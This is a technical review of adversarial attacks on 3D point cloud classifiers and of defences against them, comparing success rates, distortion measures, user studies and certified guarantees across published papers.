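A scan that misses one side of an object has fewer points, and centring the cloud shifts those that remain. If a distant scanner records only the near half of a sphere of radius 1, the centre of the recorded points lies about 0.5 from the true centre. Centring therefore moves every point by about 0.5, which is about 25 times ITA's limit on movement. A network may still recognise the object, but it no longer receives the coordinates that the attacker optimised.

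Uneven spacing also affects the geometric penalties. If GeoA3 lifts one point on a flat patch by 0.02, the curvature penalty for that point is about 14 times as large with neighbours 0.05 away as with neighbours 0.2 away. On an uneven scan, GeoA3 therefore tends to push changes into sparse areas, whether or not people are less likely to notice them there.

The KNN attack also needs normals that point outwards. With a single scan, the attacker can work out their direction because every visible surface must face the scanner. Noise is harder to deal with because random bumps can tilt the estimated normals and change the curvature.

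When Chen and colleagues added noise to clean clouds before attacking them, the G&G Attack's success rate fell from 97.2% to 58.9% on DGCNN and from 95.3% to 64.6% on CurveNet. They attribute the drop to shifts in the important points and changes in local curvature. However, the rate on DGCNN was the same whether the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. The stronger noise should badly damage a cloud of this size, so the test may not have worked as intended.

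Liu and Hu instead added noise after the attack. When they added noise along the normals with a standard deviation of 2% of the sphere's radius, equal to ITA's limit on movement, ITA's success rate on PointNet fell only from 100% to 95.7%. ITA's success rate also fell more slowly than GeoA3's when they deleted up to 20% of the points. These tests show that a finished attack can tolerate some disturbance, but the attacker still started with a clean and complete object.

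The attack by Kim and colleagues fooled PointNet slightly more often on the scans in ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40, so real scans are not necessarily harder to attack, at least for an attacker who has the network's gradients. But the attack doesn't use normals or curvature, so it doesn't test whether estimates of them are reliable on scans.

### Attacks on other tasks

Researchers have also used geometric constraints in attacks on tasks other than classification. Lang and colleagues attacked autoencoders, which a system might use to compress a scan before sending it. Their attack changes the input slightly, under a Chamfer penalty, so that the autoencoder rebuilds a different object, such as a car instead of a bench. When the attacker had access to the whole autoencoder, the output's error relative to the desired shape was only 11% higher than the autoencoder's normal error in rebuilding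 that shape.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PointCA*, attacked networks that fill in the missing parts of an object. The input is always incomplete and often uneven, so they give each point its own limit on movement:

$$\epsilon_i = \eta\,(d_i + t\,\sigma_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the average distance from point $i$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, the same quantity that statistical outlier removal uses, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those distances. The constant $\eta$ sets the overall size of the limit, and $t$ sets how much uneven spacing affects it. If the spacing is even, a point with neighbours 0.10 away may move five times as far as one with neighbours 0.02 away. Hu and colleagues report that the attack reduced the performance of completion networks from 77.9% to 16.7%.

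Tracking networks follow a moving object through a series of scans. *Adversarial Geometric Attacks for 3D Point Cloud Object Tracking* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a white-box attack on these networks. It uses curvature and other geometric features to choose important points, then moves them along their normals. It also rotates the whole cloud slightly. On KITTI, a collection of laser scans from a driving car, the attack cut the success rate of the P2B tracker from 53.3% to 29.6%.

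## Which attacks succeed most often, and which are hardest to notice?

Against an undefended network, most attacks that move points succeed almost every time. Tang and colleagues compared ten attacks on four networks and two datasets when testing their lattice constraint, and every attack had a 100% success rate. A useful ranking needs a harder test, such as whether an attack still works after a defence deletes some points, or a measure of how much the attack distorts the object.

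### Four attacks under the same conditions

Wen and colleagues compared GeoA3 with the KNN attack, Xiang and colleagues' point-moving attack and Liu and colleagues' iterative gradient attack. They ran targeted attacks on PointNet with 2,250 object-target pairs and 1,024 points per cloud. They used the original code where it was available, reimplemented the rest, and tuned each attack's settings.

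All four attacks had a 100% success rate without a defence. The table gives the rates after statistical outlier removal (SOR) deleted the most isolated points. It also gives geometric regularity $R$, which is lower for smoother clouds.

| Attack | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-moving attack | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.177 |
| Iterative gradient attack | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.166 |
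| KNN attack | 23.8% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 8.1% | 0.160 |
| GeoA3 | 83.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 11.7% | 0.097 |

GeoA3 succeeded most often at every level of SOR, but its lead shrank as SOR removed more points. With 1% removed, it succeeded 3.5 times as often as the KNN attack, and with 20% removed, only 1.4 times as often. At 20%, the iterative gradient attack succeeded only once in 2,250 attempts.

The KNN attack lost three quarters of its successes when SOR deleted about ten points per cloud. Most of its clouds apparently relied on a few isolated points, even though its penalty is supposed to prevent this. The successes that survived were fairly durable, since the success rate after 20% removal was about a third of the rate after 1% removal, compared with about a seventh for GeoA3.

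The KNN attack has no Hausdorff penalty, which may explain much of the gap. Without that penalty, GeoA3 scored 24.5% after 1% removal, with an $R$ of 0.159, almost the same as the KNN attack. The two attacks also differ in their loss functions and other penalties, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

### What other groups found

Miao and colleagues write that both attacks produce unnatural objects and often have low success rates. The low rates apply to points resampled from a rebuilt surface, so they don't contradict the 100% success rate in Wen and colleagues' test.

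In a separate test on PointNet, Miao and colleagues also applied SOR.

| Attack | Without SOR | With SOR |
|---|---|---|
| KNN attack | 32.2% | 13.4% |
| GeoA3 | 40.9% | 33.2% |
| Mesh Attack | 93.4% | 89.9% |
| ε-ISO | 99.8% | 85.4% |

GeoA3 again did better than the KNN attack and lost a smaller share of its successes to SOR. Both did much worse than the two attacks that deform a mesh.

More recent papers report high success rates for the KNN attack when the network receives the attacked points directly. Nampoothiry and colleagues report 96.4% and 98.1%, and *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* reports 99.7% on one network and 99.9% on PointNet++. Lou and colleagues compared their own method with nine others, including the KNN attack and GeoA3. In their tests, GeoA3's success rate ranged from 13.7% to 100%, depending on the network and the defence.

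In their tests of MAT-Adv, Tang and colleagues ran the KNN attack against SOR on several networks and datasets, including ModelNet10, a smaller collection with ten classes. These attacks were untargeted and could change each coordinate by up to 0.45. The table gives the success rates after SOR.

| Network and dataset | Point-moving attack | KNN attack | MAT-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ShapeNet Part | 0.4% | 70.0% | 71.6% |
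| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 5.7% | 38.0% | 76.2% |
| PointNet++, ShapeNet Part | 1.5% | 38.7% | 77.1% |
| PointNet++, ModelNet10 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| DGCNN, ShapeNet Part | 1.8% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| DGCNN, ModelNet10 | 6.5% | 68.3% | 87.3% |

The 2020 KNN attack still came within two percentage points of MAT-Adv, from 2025, in three of the six cases, but it was 19 to 38 points behind in the other three. The table leaves out the paper's PointConv results because their SOR figures on ShapeNet Part are identical to those for DGCNN for every attack, which looks like a copying error.

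SOR barely lowers the success rates of some newer attacks. In *Explicitly Perceiving and Preserving the Local Geometric Structures for 3D Point Cloud*, Liu and Hu ran targeted attacks on PointNet and report success rates after SOR of 97.4% for the shape-invariant attack, 96.8% for their own attack (MGA), and 81.0% for the spectral attack GSDA.

These figures may not be comparable with GeoA3's 83.5%, because the test conditions may have been very different. Liu and Hu also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit. It still succeeded 52.3% of the time, while the similar gradient attack in Wen and colleagues' test succeeded 0.6% of the time. PGD's limit may have prevented outliers, or Liu and Hu's SOR may have deleted fewer points, but they don't state its settings.

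Across these tests, the point-moving attack does badly against SOR and the KNN attack does better. GeoA3 does better still in the two tests that allow a direct comparison. The percentages vary greatly between tests, but the ranking is more consistent.

### Why the percentages disagree

In Tsai and colleagues' own test against SOR, the KNN attack succeeded at least 98.4% of the time when untargeted and at least 43.1% of the time with random targets. Wen and colleagues found much lower rates, from 8.1% to 23.8%.

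The KNN attack did much worse in Wen and colleagues' test than in Tsai and colleagues', even when SOR deleted only 1% of the points in Wen and colleagues' test. A stricter defence can't explain this, because Tsai and colleagues' cut-offs deleted between 16% and 50% of the points, if the distances roughly follow a bell curve.

Part of the gap comes from what counts as a success. Suppose an attack makes a network label a chair as a table, and SOR then changes the label to "sofa". This still counts as a success for an untargeted attack, but not for a targeted attack aiming for "table". SOR can also cause mistakes, which count as successes for an untargeted attack.

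The success rate also depends on the network attacked, which was PointNet++ for Tsai and colleagues and PointNet for Wen and colleagues. In the MAT-Adv tests on ModelNet10, the KNN attack's success rate after SOR was 92.0% on PointNet++ and 38.0% on PointNet, with the same goal and the same limit on movement. The 92.0% is close to Tsai and colleagues' untargeted results. On ShapeNet Part, however, the KNN attack did better on PointNet, so results can't simply be converted from one network to another.

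The two groups also ran SOR on different kinds of points. Tsai and colleagues took points from a mesh, and building the mesh may have smoothed away some isolated points before SOR could delete them. Wen and colleagues started from only 1,024 points, so the attack couldn't use a new random subset at each step and may have come to depend on a few points.

Neither group varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't possible to tell how much each one contributes to the gap. The random-target results from Tsai and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with those from Wen and colleagues, because both attacks had to make the network give one particular wrong label.

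**Limits on how far points can move** can also change which attack appears stronger. On undefended PointNet with ShapeNet Part, the KNN attack succeeded far more often than MAT-Adv (98.1% against 81.0%) when each coordinate could change by at most 0.18, but slightly less often (99.3% against 99.8%) when the limit was 0.45.

Attacks also differ in how far they go past the point where the label changes. *Eidos* (2024) describes the Boundary Projection attack, which focuses on reducing distortion once it has found a cloud that fools the network. GeoA3 instead uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the wrong label's lead grows. An attack that stops near the point where the label changes will usually distort the cloud less, but a defence can reverse it more easily. Such an attack therefore tends to rank higher when attacks are compared by distortion at 100% success than when they are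 compared by success after SOR.

In their lattice tests, Tang and colleagues set each attack to reach its highest possible success rate and then measured the distortion. On PointNet with ModelNet40, GeoA3 had the largest L2 distance of the ten attacks, possibly in part because of its loss function.

Different versions of an attack can produce very different results even within one paper. Tang and colleagues tested two attacks that they credit to Xiang and colleagues, labelled "3d-Adv" and "C&W" (for Carlini and Wagner). Both had a 100% success rate on PointNet, but 3d-Adv had a Hausdorff distance of 0.0437 and an $R$ value of 0.250, compared with 0.0032 and 0.120 for C&W.

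GeoA3's $R$ in the same paper was 0.121, which makes it look twice as smooth as one version of the older attack but no smoother than the other. The paper doesn't explain why the two versions differ, but the C&W version may have included additional distance penalties. The implementation of a familiar baseline can therefore make a new attack look much better or much worse.

### What people noticed

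Wen and colleagues tested GeoA3 on people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each trial showed pictures of an original cloud and, in random order, two attacked versions that had both fooled PointNet. One came from GeoA3 and the other from Xiang and colleagues' point-moving attack. The participant chose the version that looked more like the original.

The study collected 1,500 trials from 128 participants, each limited to 30. Participants chose GeoA3's cloud in 82.1% of the trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Answers from the same person are not independent, but the difference would be too large to attribute to chance even if each participant had answered only once.

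This shows that GeoA3's changes are less obvious than the point-moving attack's, but not that people overlook them. Participants had to choose one of the two clouds even if both looked wrong. They could also see the original, which someone inspecting a real scan usually can't. But they saw still pictures, in which a spike pointing towards the viewer is easy to miss.

The study did not include the KNN attack. Wen and colleagues write that people can easily identify the rugged surfaces it produces, but they base this on their own inspection of the point clouds.

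Developers of later attacks have judged GeoA3 similarly. Liu and Hu compared it with their own attack, ITA, on five objects with especially difficult targets. They concluded that GeoA3 disturbed the local spacing of the points in almost every case and that people would easily notice this. Miao and colleagues saw dense, irregular deformations in the surfaces produced by both GeoA3 and the KNN attack.

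*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) also criticises an earlier attack, by Lou and colleagues. It acknowledges that the attack produces few outliers but judges its deformations to be visible. In all these papers, the researchers considered their own clouds less noticeable than their rivals'. They may be right, but they chose the examples and knew which method had produced each one.

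*Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) describes backdoor attacks, in which someone plants altered examples in the training data so that the network later responds to a hidden trigger. In its study, 20 participants saw a random mixture of clean and altered clouds, which is closer to the task of spotting a suspicious scan among ordinary ones. The results can't rank the KNN attack or GeoA3, because the altered clouds contained backdoor triggers, but the same design could help compare them.

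### Do the distance measures agree with people?

Tang and colleagues later measured both attacks compared in Wen and colleagues' user study, so the study provides a small check on the measures. The table gives Tang and colleagues' results for PointNet on ModelNet40, using the "3d-Adv" version of the point-moving attack. The earth mover's distance is based on the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other when each point is paired with a different point in the other cloud. The last row shows how far the points moved within the cells of Tang and colleagues' lattice.

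| Measure | Point-moving attack | GeoA3 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | 0.00061 | 0.00046 | GeoA3 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.0437 | 0.0050 | GeoA3 |
| Change in curvature | 0.0122 | 0.0040 | GeoA3 |
| Geometric regularity $R$ | 0.250 | 0.121 | GeoA3 |
| L2 distance | 0.86 | 1.31 | Point-moving attack |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.0141 | 0.0232 | Point-moving attack |
| Movement within lattice cells | 0.89 | 1.64 | Point-moving attack |

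Participants usually found GeoA3's clouds closer to the originals. The first four measures match this judgement, but the last three do not, probably because they add up GeoA3's many small shifts, which can total more than the point-moving attack's few long ones.

This is only a rough check, because Wen and colleagues' participants saw targeted attacks, whereas Tang and colleagues measured untargeted ones. Agreement on one pair of attacks is also weak support for the first four measures, especially when one attack has such obvious outliers, but it is a more serious problem that the other three disagree on such an easy case.

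Attacks also score better on measures they minimise directly. Miao and colleagues measured the change in Gaussian curvature with the same formula that ε-ISO uses as a penalty. On PointNet, the change was 0.0004 for ε-ISO, 0.0037 for GeoA3, 0.0048 for Mesh Attack and 0.0096 for the KNN attack. By Chamfer distance, however, the KNN attack ranked second after ε-ISO, with 0.0034 compared with GeoA3's 0.0066.

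GeoA3 and the KNN attack differed even more on PointNet++. The KNN attack's Chamfer distance was about a seventh of GeoA3's, but its change in Gaussian curvature was four times as large. Either attack could therefore be called less noticeable, depending on the measure used.

$R$ has a similar bias, because Wen and colleagues designed both it and GeoA3 around the idea that surfaces should be smooth. GeoA3 also had an advantage on $R$ in Tang and colleagues' tests, but this depended on the network and the objects. On PointNet with ModelNet40, $R$ was 0.121 for GeoA3 and 0.220 for the shape-invariant attack. On DGCNN with ShapeNet Part, GeoA3 did worse, at 0.199 compared with 0.160.

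According to *Eidos*, the kNN distance is meant to measure how natural a cloud looks, not how hard a change is to notice. It uses only the attacked cloud, so an evenly spaced sphere would score well even if the original object was a chair. The same objection applies to $R$. Whether this is a weakness depends on whether the observer can see the original. Without it, they can judge only whether the cloud looks natural, but Wen and colleagues asked participants to judge how closely it matched the original.

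Even the two most common measures, Chamfer and Hausdorff distance, can rank two attacks in opposite orders. In Liu and Hu's targeted attacks on PointNet, the shape-invariant attack had a smaller Chamfer distance than GSDA (0.0002 compared with 0.0007) but a Hausdorff distance more than six times as large.

Attack rankings can also change between computer models of objects and real scans. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* measured how much several attacks on the same network changed curvature.

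| Attack | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN (real scans) | ShapeNet Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-invariant attack | 0.0027 | 0.0189 | 0.0044 |
| KNN attack | 0.0039 | 0.0094 | 0.0069 |
| Point-moving attack | 0.0051 | 0.0067 | 0.0046 |

The ranking of the attacks on ScanObjectNN is the exact reverse of their ranking on ModelNet40. Noise in real scans may be partly responsible, since the shape-invariant attack needs a good estimate of the surface's direction to keep its points on the surface. An attack that scores well on clean CAD models may therefore be easier to notice on real scans.

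Evidence is more convincing when an attack does well on measures it doesn't minimise. Tang and colleagues' lattice version of the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't penalise $R$, yet on PointNet with ModelNet40 its $R$ was 0.113, slightly below GeoA3's 0.121, and it beat GeoA3 on the other distortion measures too. It may well be harder to notice than GeoA3, but Tang and colleagues didn't test it on people.

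*SCOOTER* (2025) collected human judgements of unrestricted image attacks, which can make large changes as long as the image still looks natural. How hard an attack's changes were to notice did not correlate with its success rate against networks or its ability to transfer to other networks. Success rates may therefore be a poor guide to which point cloud attacks are hardest to notice.

The same study compared people's ratings with 15 measures that need the original image. Even TOPIQ, the measure that matched people best overall, rarely had a correlation above 0.3, where 1 would mean it ranked the images exactly as people did. For three of the attacks, the correlation was close to zero. Ratings from vision-language models, which process both images and text, were useful as a rough first estimate but did not fully match people's.

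## How well do defences stop these attacks?

A defence can clean a point cloud before the network classifies it, train the network to withstand attacks, or guarantee that a limited change won't alter the label. Researchers usually measure a defence by accuracy, the share of attacked clouds that the network still labels correctly. Accuracy and the attack's success rate don't always add up to 100%, because a targeted attack can miss its target and still cause a wrong label. Networks mislabel some clean clouds too, so accuracy on clean clouds is roughly the most a defence can restore.

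### Cleaning the input

DUP-Net, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in 2018, runs statistical outlier removal (SOR) and then passes the remaining points to an upsampling network trained on ordinary objects to produce a denser, more even cloud. On PointNet, DUP-Net raised accuracy against the point-moving attack from 0.7% to 84.5%, and lowered accuracy on clean clouds only from 88.3% to 86.3%. SOR alone reached 81.4% and upsampling alone 23.9%, so most of the benefit came from deleting outliers. When the attack had removed 200 points, upsampling alone reached 48.1% and DUP-Net 43.7%, because SOR deletes even more of the object.

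IF-Defense, by Wu and colleagues, also starts with SOR but then tries to restore the original surface. It uses an implicit function network, which takes a position in space and estimates the probability that the position lies inside the object. This network learns from clean shapes, so it tends to predict smooth, plausible surfaces even when its input is noisy. IF-Defense then moves the points for 200 steps to minimise

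$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(f(z, x_i),\, 0.2\big) \;-\; 500 \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{kNN}(x_i)} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \, e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / h^2}$$

Here $z$ is the network's summary of the whole cloud, $f(z, x_i)$ is the estimated probability at point $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is cross-entropy. The first term pulls each point towards the surface, which Wu and colleagues take to be where the probability is 0.2. The second term is meant to space the points evenly, but with their setting of $h = 0.03$ it only pushes apart points closer than about 0.021, so it mainly breaks up tight clusters.

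Wu and colleagues also tried building a mesh from the predicted surface and drawing new points from it, but thin parts could disappear. In one example, a chair lost its legs and PointNet labelled it a monitor. Moving the existing points avoids this because the first term has almost no effect where the network has missed a part, so the points there stay in place.

The table gives accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds, followed by accuracy under the simplified KNN attack with random targets.

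| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% / 8.5% | 89.3% / 0.0% | 91.5% / 20.0% | 88.5% / 3.1% |
| SOR | 87.9% / 76.6% | 87.0% / 61.4% | 88.6% / 55.9% | 87.3% / 26.1% |
| DUP-Net | 87.8% / 80.3% | 85.8% / 74.9% | 53.5% / 35.5% | 78.7% / 43.8% |
| IF-Defense | 87.6% / 87.0% | 89.0% / 85.6% | 89.2% / 82.3% | 88.2% / 81.1% |
| Adversarial training | 88.3% / 19.2% | 89.1% / 8.6% | 90.2% / 16.0% | 88.9% / 15.6% |

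DUP-Net does badly on DGCNN even without an attack, because upsampling makes the cloud much denser and so changes the nearest neighbours that DGCNN relies on. IF-Defense keeps the usual number of points. It also benefited in this test because Wu and colleagues trained the classifiers on restored clouds as well as clean ones. Without that step, clean accuracy fell by up to five percentage points.

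### Why restoration works where outlier removal fails

The KNN attack mostly moves points along the surface and keeps them close together, so SOR deletes few of them. On PointConv, SOR restored accuracy to just 26.1%. Like resampling, IF-Defense changes the spacing of the points again, which undoes much of what the attack did.

GeoA3 leaves small, smooth bumps, and each point on a bump still has close neighbours, so SOR misses many of these points. IF-Defense's implicit function network has learned what whole objects look like and may flatten a shallow bump that doesn't fit. This would explain why, in tests reported in *APC*, PointNet correctly labelled 65.8% of GeoA3's clouds after SOR and 81.3% after IF-Defense.

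A smooth change can survive restoration if it is large enough to look like part of a plausible object. In Wu and colleagues' tests, LG-GAN, which rebuilds the whole cloud, moved points much further on average than the KNN attack. Under LG-GAN, PointNet's accuracy was only 48.1% after IF-Defense, and PointNet++'s was 17.5%. Missing parts are also hard to restore. With 200 points removed, IF-Defense raised PointNet's accuracy from 40.2% to 64.6%.

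### Training on attacked clouds

Adversarial training shows the network attacked clouds with their correct labels while it learns. In its standard form, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y,\, \theta) \Big]$$

For each training object $x$ with label $y$, an attack searches the allowed changes $S$ for the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss. In 2019, Liu and colleagues tried this and other simple defences and concluded that point cloud classifiers were "more easily defended" than image classifiers.

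The results above don't support that optimism. Wu and colleagues trained their networks on clouds produced by the point-moving attack, yet PointNet's accuracy was 19.2% under the KNN attack and only 25.4% under the attack it was trained against. However, the comparison with cleaning methods is not quite fair. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their attacks on an adversarially trained network use that network's own gradients, while their attacks on the cleaning methods ignore the cleaning step.

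Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* that PointNet's max-pooling also limits how much the network can learn from attacked clouds. For each feature, max-pooling passes the gradient to only one of the cloud's 1,024 points, so the others contribute nothing to that step of training. Sun and colleagues trained PointNet with several kinds of pooling, then attacked it with 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), changing each coordinate by at most 0.05.

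| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Median pooling slows down the attack during training, so the network learns from weak examples. Sun and colleagues designed DeepSym, which sorts the values of each feature across all points and feeds the sorted list to a small network. Every point can then affect the result, and the order of the points still doesn't matter. When the attacks during training took 20 steps instead of seven, DeepSym reached 47.0%, compared with 18.5% for max-pooling.

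A defence can appear strong only because it hides gradients that an attacker could use. One warning sign is a black-box attack that works better than a white-box attack. Sun and colleagues found that the white-box attacks worked better against DeepSym, whose accuracy was 52.5% and 55.4% under two iterative white-box attacks and about 72% to 73% under three black-box attacks.

### The combined recipe from 2023

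*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares defences under the same rules and combines their most useful parts into a "bag of tricks". The benchmark has eleven untargeted attacks, of which one adds 100 points, one removes 200, and nine move points by up to 0.16 per coordinate. The attacker builds every cloud on a substitute PointNet, then uses it against eight networks without knowing their parameters or defences. Such attacks are much easier to defend against than white-box attacks.

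The benchmark's defence recipe combines SOR, the restoration network from IF-Defense, and hybrid training. Hybrid training divides the objects of each class into equal parts and applies a different attack to each part. The benchmark uses three attacks for this training. One adds 200 points, another removes 300, and the third moves points with PGD. Averaged over all attacks and networks, accuracy was 83.5% with the full recipe, 79.4% with hybrid training alone, 78.4% with IF-Defense, 75.2% with SOR and 67.1% without a defence.

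The next table includes PCT, a classifier based on the transformer. In a transformer, each point's features can depend on those of every other point.

| Network | Clouds | No defence | SOR | IF-Defense | Hybrid training | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Clean | 87.6% | 87.0% | 85.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% |
| PointNet | KNN attack | 45.1% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| PointNet | GeoA3 | 61.3% | 73.2% | 82.7% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
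| PointNet | Shape-invariant attack | 31.4% | 63.2% | 68.6% | 53.1% | 76.3% |
| DGCNN | Clean | 89.4% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| DGCNN | KNN attack | 70.1% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 86.4% |
| DGCNN | GeoA3 | 77.4% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 82.7% | 84.8% |
| DGCNN | Shape-invariant attack | 51.0% | 73.6% | 77.9% | 66.3% | 81.8% |
| PCT | Clean | 90.0% | 88.4% | 88.3% | – | 83.3% |
| PCT | KNN attack | 67.1% | 85.0% | 85.9% | – | 82.4% |
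| PCT | GeoA3 | 78.3% | 80.3% | 85.3% | – | 80.7% |
| PCT | Shape-invariant attack | 41.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% | – | 78.3% |

The shape-invariant attack is the most effective of the three in every column. GeoA3 transfers poorly, so even undefended DGCNN and PCT classify more than three quarters of its adversarial clouds correctly. Against GeoA3, IF-Defense alone does slightly better than the full recipe on DGCNN and clearly better on PCT. The full recipe also lowers PCT's clean accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

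The full recipe's higher average comes partly from attacks used in its training. Under PGD, PointNet's accuracy was 76.7% with the full recipe and 44.9% with IF-Defense, and PGD was one of the three attacks in hybrid training. Hybrid training alone did worse than SOR against the KNN attack on both PointNet and DGCNN, so training on one set of attacks doesn't necessarily help with another.

Some of the benchmark's figures are doubtful. On PCT and three other networks, hybrid training and IF-Defense have identical accuracy under both the KNN attack and AdvPC, which looks like a copying error. The table above therefore omits hybrid training on PCT, and the 85.9% for IF-Defense may also be wrong. In another table, Ji and colleagues give IF-Defense's accuracy against GeoA3 as 65.7%, which doesn't match the 82.7% for PointNet.

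### A guarantee for a limited number of points

A defence that works well against known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) instead proves that no attack on a limited number of points can change the label. The defence draws many random subsets of a cloud, classifies each subset, and outputs the label with the most votes. If the attacker has changed only a few points, most small subsets contain none of them.

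Suppose the cloud has $n$ points, each subset has $k$, and the attacker moves $r$ points. Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The label can't change if

$$1 - \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \; < \; \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

The left side is the probability that a subset contains at least one moved point. In the worst case, every such subset switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by twice that probability. If 30 of 2,048 points are moved and each subset has 16 points, the probability is about 0.21, so the gap can narrow by about 42 percentage points. A vote of 75% to 20% is therefore safe, but the attack could change the result of a 60% to 30% vote.

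PointGuard estimates the vote from 10,000 subsets, so its guarantee holds with 99.99% confidence rather than certainty. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, its certified accuracy was 69.7% for 30 moved points, which means that it labelled 69.7% of the test objects correctly and could guarantee that moving 30 points any distance would not change those labels. An undefended PointNet had 0% accuracy under an actual attack on 30 points.

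PointGuard's guarantee doesn't cover the KNN attack or GeoA3, which can move every point. With subsets of 16 points, even a unanimous vote protects against at most 86 moved points out of 2,048. Smaller subsets would raise this limit, but they also make clean objects harder to recognise. PointGuard is more relevant to attacks such as the one by Kim and colleagues, which moved 36 points on average in clouds of 1,024, where the limit would be only 43.

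PointGuard also covers added and removed points. Its certified accuracy is 73.4%, 64.3% and 53.5% when an attacker removes 50, 100 and 150 points, respectively. Zhou and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy for DUP-Net, but only under one attack, so a better attack could lower it. A later defence, *PointCert* (2023), gives deterministic guarantees, which don't depend on random sampling.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

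An adaptive attack takes the defence into account while searching for a change to the point cloud. Zhou and colleagues relied on SOR to block gradients, but Sun and colleagues used an approximation that lets gradients through. DUP-Net's upsampling network needed no approximation, since gradients pass through it as they do through any other network.

| Attack on PointNet with DUP-Net | Accuracy | Mean L2 distance |
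|---|---|---|
| Ignores the defence | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Takes upsampling into account | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Takes SOR and upsampling into account | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The successful attack needed about twice the distortion, although Sun and colleagues considered its clouds almost indistinguishable from the originals. A plain PGD attack broke DUP-Net without the extra distortion, changing each coordinate by at most 0.01 and leaving accuracy at 5.4%. Such small shifts create few outliers for SOR to delete.

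Ma and co-workers published a joint-gradient attack on SOR in the same year. According to Liu, Jia and Gong, it achieved high success rates against several classifiers even with DUP-Net in place.

Sun and colleagues also tested GvG-PointNet++, a network that tries to detect tampering. It predicts the object's centre from each local region and ignores regions whose predictions are too far off. An attacker can target these predictions so that the network ignores too much of the object to classify it. With changes limited to 0.05 per coordinate, this attack reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 5.4% under the ordinary attack.

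Wu and colleagues tested their own defence, IF-Defense, with an adaptive attack. Accuracy fell to 65.9% on PointNet, 63.8% on PointNet++, 61.8% on DGCNN and 60.1% on PointConv. IF-Defense kept accuracy much higher than DUP-Net did, but its test was less direct, because the attack distorted the surface that the restoration network predicts without tracing how each change affected the final label. The results show only that worst-case accuracy is no higher than these figures, although Wu and colleagues call them a worst-case bound. A more direct attack might lower accuracy further.

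### Defences and networks since 2025

*APC* (Adversarial Point Counterattack) trains a small network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds to calculate a corrective shift for every point. The loss is lower when the corrected cloud is classified correctly, has a small Chamfer distance to the clean cloud, and produces similar features inside the classifier. The network needs one pass per cloud, whereas IF-Defense needs 200 steps, and it can protect classifiers that were not used in its training.

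A version trained on a single attack reached 86.2% accuracy against that attack on ModelNet40, but only 74.8% on average against the others. The final version trains on three attacks: one that moves points, one that moves them while preserving the shape, and one that removes them. The table gives accuracy under untargeted versions of the KNN attack and GeoA3, in that order. In the paper, an undefended network has 87.6% accuracy on clean clouds.

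| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 33.7% | 1.9% / 0.0% |
| SOR | 65.3% / 65.8% | 50.4% / 80.6% | 31.7% / 72.9% |
| DUP-Net | 75.3% / 76.2% | 59.8% / 82.1% | 34.7% / 40.2% |
| IF-Defense | 80.4% / 81.3% | 73.7% / 82.8% | 70.3% / 82.7% |
| Adversarial training | 68.4% / 81.5% | 52.1% / 85.4% | 51.9% / 84.8% |
| Hybrid training | 79.6% / 81.1% | 79.6% / 87.7% | 52.1% / 85.4% |
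| APC | 84.0% / 83.3% | 83.3% / 84.6% | 77.3% / 83.9% |

APC does best against the KNN attack on all three networks, but hybrid training does better than APC against GeoA3 on PointNet++ and DGCNN. The KNN attack is harder to stop than GeoA3 in every defended case except APC on PointNet. Wen and colleagues found GeoA3 harder to stop when they tested both attacks against SOR, but their attacks were targeted. Which attack is harder to stop may therefore depend on the attacker's goal as well as the defence.

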